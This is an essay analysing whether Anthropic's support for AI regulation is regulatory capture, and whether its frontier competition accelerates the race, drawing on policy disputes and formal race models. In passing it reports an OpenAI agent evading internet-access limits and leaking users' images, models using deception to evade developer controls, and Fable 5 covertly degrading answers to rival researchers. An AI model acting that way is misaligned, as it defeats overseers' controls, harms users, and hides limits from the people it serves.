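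Most of the industry's political money went to the side opposing strict state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political group on that side, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future's and Meta's totals together were more than nine times Anthropic's gift. In direct federal lobbying, Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

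This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that large labs are using safety laws to keep out small ones, because most of the large labs' money went to opposing them. It doesn't rule out the narrower charge that the laws favour Anthropic over other large labs. Meta, for example, had long released its best models as open weights, and a developer has more trouble controlling a model that anyone can download.

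By mid-2026 the labs disagreed more about who could stop a model than about whether to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that outside evaluators under OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. It also noted that most of what OpenAI's plan needed did not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

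OpenAI did insist on the authority of governments. A day before Anthropic proposed that companies coordinate a possible pause, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. The principle is reasonable but hard to reconcile with a plan in which a bad evaluation can't stop a release.

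### Sacks and the start-ups

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company more than anyone else for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of what AI was becoming.

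Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing from harming them. He added that SB 53 exempts small companies from its main requirements. This is a good answer for start-ups that build on Claude, but a less complete one for those that want to train their own frontier models, since Anthropic loses sales to them if they succeed.

Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence on state AI bills, many of which have nothing to do with frontier models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, complains about proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to software. Those bills don't resemble anything in Anthropic's framework.

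But Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, doesn't accept that the revenue thresholds are enough to protect start-ups. He reports that start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them higher compliance costs, and he would judge a law by what happens to companies in practice. Exempt companies could still face costs. A bank might require every AI supplier to provide the documents that the law requires only of large ones. Investors might also worry that all the duties will apply at once when a company grows past $500 million. Frazier adds that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can concentrate economic power, which is one of the dangers Amodei warns about.

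Nobody has shown how large these indirect costs are. If the law leads a hundred start-ups to spend $50,000 each on documents they don't legally need, the total is $5 million. That is small for the industry, but spending $50,000 is painful for a company with ten employees.

### Gomez and the agreement to slow down

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing frontier AI development. To him the plan looked like an attempt to restrict competition under another name, in which the labs that already lead the market would write everyone else's safety rules (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

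Parts of the plan do resemble what competition law exists to prevent. Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs or to exempt some of them from antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already introduced a bill in July with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, though its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would still apply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning a joint standards body, which some critics feared would leave out smaller companies and developers of open models.

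Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its form. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of Cohere and both improve by one unit of ability a month. If a law halves everyone's speed, Cohere needs twelve months instead of six to reach Anthropic's present level, so Anthropic's lead in time doubles. If the law instead forbids any model above Anthropic's present level until better safeguards exist, Cohere can catch up in six months while Anthropic waits. A limit on speed therefore suits the leader much better than a limit on ability. Amodei's proposed legislation includes a speed limit on automated AI research, so Gomez has reason to ask how it would affect companies that are behind.

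Gomez also has a motive to object. Cohere could have followed its own safety framework without ever testing whether a model helps people build weapons, so a common standard that included such tests would cost Cohere more than it would cost Anthropic. That difference in cost also supports his point about who would pay.

### What Dean Ball meant

In June 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball accused Anthropic of anticompetitive conduct over Fable 5's hidden safeguard against helping people develop rival frontier models. His accusation was not about the $500 million threshold or any proposed law. Fortune (2026) contrasts the safeguard with Fable's limits on biology and hacking, which are disclosed to the user when they take effect.

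Anthropic defended the restriction by saying that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the company's decision to back down and make the restriction visible, but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether.

The conduct Ball objects to fits Salop and Scheffman's account better than anything Anthropic has done in politics, though it isn't regulatory capture, because the government was not involved. The burden fell on people building competing models, while Anthropic exempted itself, since it uses Claude heavily in its own AI research. Only a small share of traffic was affected, but that is not very reassuring, because only a small share of users build frontier models.

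Anthropic can reply that automated AI research is dangerous, and that the danger is lower if fewer companies use Claude for it. This reply would be more convincing if Anthropic had limited its own use in the same way.

### The June framework and the leaked bill

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The FAA certifies that aircraft are safe but, unlike Stigler's Civil Aeronautics Board, doesn't decide how many airlines may compete. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which details the proposal, would apply the rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules could therefore cover a young frontier lab with little revenue but a very large research budget.

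Some of the framework would burden Anthropic less than its rivals. For example, it would require a risk report every six months, and Anthropic was the only lab that already published them. But the power to block a release would threaten the developer of the most capable model first, and in June that was arguably Anthropic. A company that wanted regulation only to hurt its rivals would have left this power out, as OpenAI did, so the framework is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants rules mainly for others.

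The framework would also require developers to tell the government within 15 days if a model used deception to get around their controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Customers would seldom learn of such an incident otherwise.

By late September Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a visibly unfinished 37-page text that never mentions Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

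| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing and shared funding suggested | Certify themselves and register; labs may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court in Washington, for an initial 45 days |
| Grounds for stopping it | A significant risk of catastrophe, or missing reports and evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
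| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | States lose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations |

States would have kept their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection, according to Rijo.

Hashim explains why safety advocates were so angry. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to make its own detailed case to a court, which would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have had to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin of Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could not have set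 standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

Labs would also have chosen their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic had warned of this in its framework in June and suggested assigning evaluators at random. If one evaluator in five were lenient, a lab could choose a lenient one every time, but random assignment would give it one only a fifth of the time.

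Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. An early version would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group called even that plan too weak. But the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators and didn't restrict state courts in the same way. The Anthropic draft had better provisions on security and automated AI research. Hashim still concludes that it reads like a victory for Anthropic's business interests.

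*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the company's reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants in law. He promised to narrow the override of state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He defended the use of a court as protection against abuse, and compared it with emergency powers over workplace safety and dangerous chemicals.

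Mowshowitz thinks the comparison helps Anthropic's critics. Under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and the argument comes later. He also thinks frontier AI needs a quicker response than an ordinary workplace hazard, because a mistake might be impossible to undo.

Cimino said the draft's danger threshold came straight from California law, but California uses those numbers to define the risks a company must assess and report. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and required the risk to be imminent. A judge can recognise an imminent cyberattack. But if an evaluator found signs that a model had hidden aims and couldn't say when it might act on them, Commerce would have struggled to meet the test, even though the draft listed models that evade their developers' controls as one of its dangers. This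 would have made the bill weakest on alignment, which is what outsiders most need help judging.

The draft doesn't look much like a barrier to newcomers. It kept a $500 million revenue test, and safety advocates, not small competitors, objected most. It looks much worse compared with the laws it would have displaced. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws show that legislators were prepared to demand more.

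Anthropic may also have less influence than its accusers suppose. It promised within days to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Amodei asked Congress for regulation again at the end of November, his proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

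On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the bill is weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy on his part. But he has argued that good regulation may be necessary to prevent a catastrophe, so he might be expected to read his company's proposal before it goes to Congress.

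### What the reputation was worth in the Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 seems to count against the charge of regulatory capture, since a captured government would presumably treat the company well. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way by the 27 February deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

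Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law, so Anthropic regained access to much of the government but not to defence contracts. The courts had not settled the dispute when the company filed its prospectus in the autumn.

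The reputation did bring Anthropic allies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting its case, and Microsoft filed another. This mildly supports Amodei's claim that people at rival companies notice responsible conduct. OpenAI's own response was more mixed, as it was readier to claim the same limits as Anthropic than to lose a contract over them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon had accepted those limits, but OpenAI's agreement allowed all lawful uses, so the limits depended a good deal on how the government interpreted the law.

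Consumers also rewarded the refusal. Amodei has since asked for legislation on one of the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. In his June essay, he proposed requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials. Such a law would bind the government more than any lab, so it is hard to call it a barrier to competitors.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

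In June the government again restricted Anthropic, ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch both models off for everyone. The order cited national security but gave no details. Stratechery notes that the jailbreak behind the order appears to have come to light through Amazon, which is itself one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Claude through its cloud service. Anthropic's senior staff went to Washington to argue that the dispute was a misunderstanding, while White House officials suggested that the company's leaders had been careless about a legitimate security concern.

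Despite its reputation for caution, Anthropic did not get a hearing before the order arrived. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the two actions together as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The United States had in effect acquired the power to block releases, as Anthropic was asking, but without the evaluations, published reasons or right of appeal that Anthropic wanted.

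Because of those differences, Anthropic could object to the order and still consistently support regulation. In its framework, published the same month, Anthropic said that an agency should act only on specific violations, treat models of equal ability alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly. The unexplained order about users' nationality met none of these conditions.

The experience probably also shaped the leaked bill. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. This would explain why the bill made it so hard for the Commerce Department to stop a model, only months after Anthropic had been fairly relaxed about letting an agency do so. Cimino said the bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the government could still have issued another order like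 June's, and the new obstacles would have applied mainly to the more orderly procedure. Mowshowitz thinks the June order did lasting damage to American technology's reputation for reliability, and takes it as an argument for a formal power to suspend a model first and hear the company's challenge quickly afterwards.

### Thompson's argument about licence

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked in June why Anthropic had released Fable 5 if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it was fighting a government that was doing "exactly what you claim to want". He found the company's behaviour understandable for business reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars on models that were soon imitated by cheaper open models, mostly Chinese. A lab in that position can't afford to withhold its best model, and it needs a direct relationship with users that a cheaper imitator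 can't easily take away.

Every frontier lab feels this pressure, but Thompson thinks Anthropic justifies giving in to it differently. Because Anthropic believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels free to favour its business aggressively and even to defy the government. If the world is safer with Anthropic in front, then more revenue, data and lead time all count as contributions to safety. An Anthropic manager who proposed giving rival researchers worse answers could sincerely defend the idea as a safeguard, whereas a manager at another company would have to defend it as good for profits.

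This explains the hidden limit in Fable 5 better than greed or fear alone does. It also makes the test for capture harder to apply. Yandle's Baptists knew they did not profit from the rules they supported, but a company that sincerely equates its own success with the public interest may support rules that favour itself without noticing.

Thompson's argument can explain too much. It accounts for the release of a dangerous model, but it would also account for a refusal to the Pentagon, since both follow from Anthropic's confidence in its own judgement. Anthropic's response when outsiders say it has confused its own interests with safety is more informative. Within about two days it apologised for the hidden safeguard, and within four it promised to rewrite the bill, though it kept the restriction on AI development.

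Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard itself, but outsiders learned of the bill only because someone leaked it. A company's endorsements and essays are public, but the exact wording it offers to legislators is usually private, so it could earn a reputation for supporting regulation while asking for less of it.

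## Whether competing at the frontier speeds up the race

Anthropic can lobby Congress and set an example for other labs largely because it sells some of the best models in the world, but each better model gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead both increases a lab's influence on its rivals and speeds up the field. The fifth premise of his theory is that the gain in influence outweighs the harm from speeding up. Formal models of races can help identify what determines whether it does.

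### What a new competitor does to the leader's caution

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

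Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and each thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A trailing team will then take almost any risk to win, so the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a new lab appears 0.2 behind the leader, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80% even though the newcomer never wins. If the newcomer instead arrives 0.7 ahead of the old leader, the chance falls to 30%.

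Whether a newcomer raises or lowers the risk of disaster therefore depends on whether it widens or narrows the gap between the leading teams. How much the teams dislike losing to one another also matters. If each valued a rival's safe success half as highly as its own, a lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60% instead of 80%. A lab that narrowed the gap could partly offset this by making its rivals less afraid of one another's success.

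### Helping the more careful lab

Recruits, investors and customers who choose Anthropic for its safety are in effect subsidising it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a subsidy of this kind. In the model, each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A typical subsidy halves the price one lab pays for computing power.

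Subsidising a lab that was much more worried about safety than its rivals usually made the outcome safer than subsidising the rivals, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more worried often made it less safe. The subsidy puts the rival further behind, so the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful lab may not be able to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both avoid one is 81%. If a subsidy raises the careful lab's chance to 94% but the rival's falls to 84%, the combined chance drops to 79%.

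Whether helping a more cautious lab lowers the risk of disaster depends on how much more cautious it is than its rivals and whether only the winner can cause a disaster. If any lab can cause one, a much more worried lab is no longer necessarily the better one to help. A large enough subsidy lowers the risk in either case, because the rivals give up competing and the favoured lab can then be careful. Anthropic doesn't have an advantage that large, since its quarterly revenue is less than twice OpenAI's. Both labs also have a D+ for existential safety on the AI Safety Index, which suggests that Anthropic is somewhat more careful than OpenAI at most, rather than much more careful.

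Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them. The labs in their model also value safety only because they would lose their winnings in a disaster, and the researchers note that a lab that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Anthropic presumably falls between the two.

### Prizes and a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models the present race more directly. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, while the share it devotes to safety stays at 5%. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every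 lab has at stake.

Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule that slowed every lab equally would leave the odds of winning unchanged and count the whole hazard, so the labs together would accept the month for only 0.25%.

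| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race, each spending 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One of three labs almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule binds three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The period lasts 18 months with three labs racing and would last 69 months under a common rule. The arrival of a third lab, the case closest to the fifth premise, raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If the third lab also led all three to spend five times as much on safety, the chance would be 54%, almost the same as with two labs. A fivefold increase would be hard to achieve. Anthropic put its safety work at about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, although Gan's 5% is a share of a larger total.

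One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what a common rule would. How rivals respond depends on the ratio of the prize to whatever else each lab has at stake. With three labs, a small step back by one leads its rivals to slow a little if the ratio is above 3, because they are already likelier to win and have more to lose, and to speed up if it is below 3. In Gan's main case the ratio is exactly 3, so a small step back has no effect on rivals.

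The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The 75% chance at full speed is a judgement that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

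### Evidence that Anthropic sped up its rivals

Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable. He believes Anthropic sped up the race by building better models, giving Chinese labs stronger models to copy, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He joined in October 2024, so he saw only the later part of this history, and he gives no figures.

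Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei about extinction, Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. So8res points out that Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

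*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from the company's own records. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

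According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), the loss was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI had not released. Most of the improvement came in the last year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

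Anthropic became a major competitor during those three years, so competition from it did not obviously speed up OpenAI's pretraining. It may have sped up the later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI made nearly all its progress at the time in those stages. The surge in 2026 coincided with Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, but also with AI doing more of the research. It is plausible that Anthropic sped up the race, and even likely given how closely the labs watch each other, but nobody has measured the effect.

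### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* publicly attacked Anthropic's reputation on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety brand to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined the statement, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, signed it.

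The signatories want very different things. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a prominent advocate of faster AI development, while Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, so they can hardly both object to Anthropic for speeding up AI. Some signatories run AI companies of their own. Others have less obvious motives, including the two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Their signing is consistent with the institute's index, which gave Anthropic the best grade of nine companies, because that grade was only a C+.

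Anthropic openly announced the largest change to its pledges, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits the leaked draft bill better. The statement gives no evidence about how much Anthropic has accelerated the field, so it adds little to the case against the fifth premise.

The statement does show a drawback of safety differentiation. Its signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. Such criticism could push a lab to make honest claims. It could also lead other labs to make fewer safety claims, since xAI, which doesn't present itself that way, draws no such statements.

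### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, attacks the reasoning behind the company. Writing as So8res, he says AI companies' leaders think their technology could destroy humanity, but defend building it by saying that they can't stop its development and can at least race more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure what the right choice is in that position, beyond trying to change the situation.

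Every lab can be right that it can't stop the race alone, and all of them can still end up worse off by acting on that belief. Suppose four labs would each stop if the other three did, but each carries on because it expects the others to. A fifth lab that joins for the same reason adds one more company that would have to agree to stop.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that ChatGPT appeared before Claude was on sale, so the commercial race began without Anthropic. Amodei regards a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because of AI's potential benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

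This is a good reason to think there would have been a race without Anthropic, but a weaker reason to think it would have been as fast. Two labs also race in Gan's model, but they take about 28 months instead of 18. Each lab Gan adds brings its own computing power, and a defender could object that Anthropic's staff and investors would otherwise have gone to its rivals. But Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who held the industry's total resources fixed and found that dividing them among more labs still shifted resources towards speed.

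The rest of the defence concerns influence. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) lists the best arguments for the company before rejecting its approach. They include that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy, that its models behave better than OpenAI's, and that it probably improves competitors' safety practices. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research before going further, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

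Critics and defenders also disagree about how difficult alignment is. CA23 writes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if the danger from misaligned AI were negligible. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to anyone who believes that competence and a real concern for safety will be enough, but that everyone's prospects look grim if the problems are much harder than that. In Gan's model, an extra competitor does less harm if the danger at full speed is lower.

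The benefits Anthropic can claim so far are mostly more disclosure and closer inspection. These make each month of development safer but don't slow the race. If Anthropic helped bring about a binding common limit, the gain in Gan's model would far exceed the harm from adding a third lab.

### Two labs slow down in the same autumn

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, about five hours apart. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Zarkesh adds that the company moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers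 to safety work.

The delay matters for hidden alignment work because it is partly about a model's aims, unlike the nine decisions that Amodei listed in October. But it would reduce the danger only slightly. If it set one of Gan's three labs back by six weeks and the others carried on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, or to about 72% if all three waited. These figures are rough because Gan models a steady reduction in research, not a single delay.

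OpenAI paused work on its strongest models before Anthropic's delay, but disclosed this later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also reveal that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of those models in September, and that doing so hurt the company competitively. The pause followed a series of security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one, an agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access, reached public chatbot services and leaked users' images. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay.

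| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | AI that improves itself without human oversight | AI so far beyond people that they lose control, even if it is aligned |
| What it would measure | Loss, ability after training, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research | Loss, together with other measurements |
| Who would set the limits | Legislators | The labs, with no stated role for government |

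### Matching, or promoting a convenient measure

The labs did match each other on disclosure. OpenAI published its loss even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Several people who follow AI safety closely praised the decision, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said it was more than Anthropic had done. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why the measure was poor, and four days later Anthropic did both. Public praise for OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic, much as Amodei's theory predicts, except that OpenAI set the example.

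They agree less about what to limit. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

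The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that a lab could worsen a model's loss through training without making the model less capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

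An independent estimate supports the first objection. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Each position suits the company that holds it. A limit on loss would not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic's argument would delay a limit that its rival had proposed. But neither position is purely self-serving. Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses some gains and is hard to compare between labs, and Kaplan wants to use other measures alongside loss. One of those measures could restrict Anthropic early, because the company already relies heavily on Claude for AI research.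 Outsiders can't tell which lab a given limit on loss would stop first, because labs divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

Formal models differ on whether the new openness will help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. Jensen and colleagues describe later work in which disclosure usually reduced risk, except in a very bitter race that a lab could almost certainly win by skimping on safety. Gan cites work suggesting that labs find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see one another's abilities.

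Eight days before Kaplan replied, Zarkesh had worried about how Anthropic would respond. He argued that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other labs, so each sign of good faith from a rival weakens its case for staying ahead. That gives its staff a reason to see a rival's safety measures as insincere. He called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch", though he accepted that OpenAI might also expect a limit on loss to favour it. He predicted that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and might struggle to separate them from its commercial interests.

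Kaplan's objections are reasonable, as Zarkesh expected, but Kaplan also published data that Anthropic had kept secret and offered to work on shared measures. If either lab accepted a limit that stopped its own next model before its rival's, that would be much better evidence of matching.
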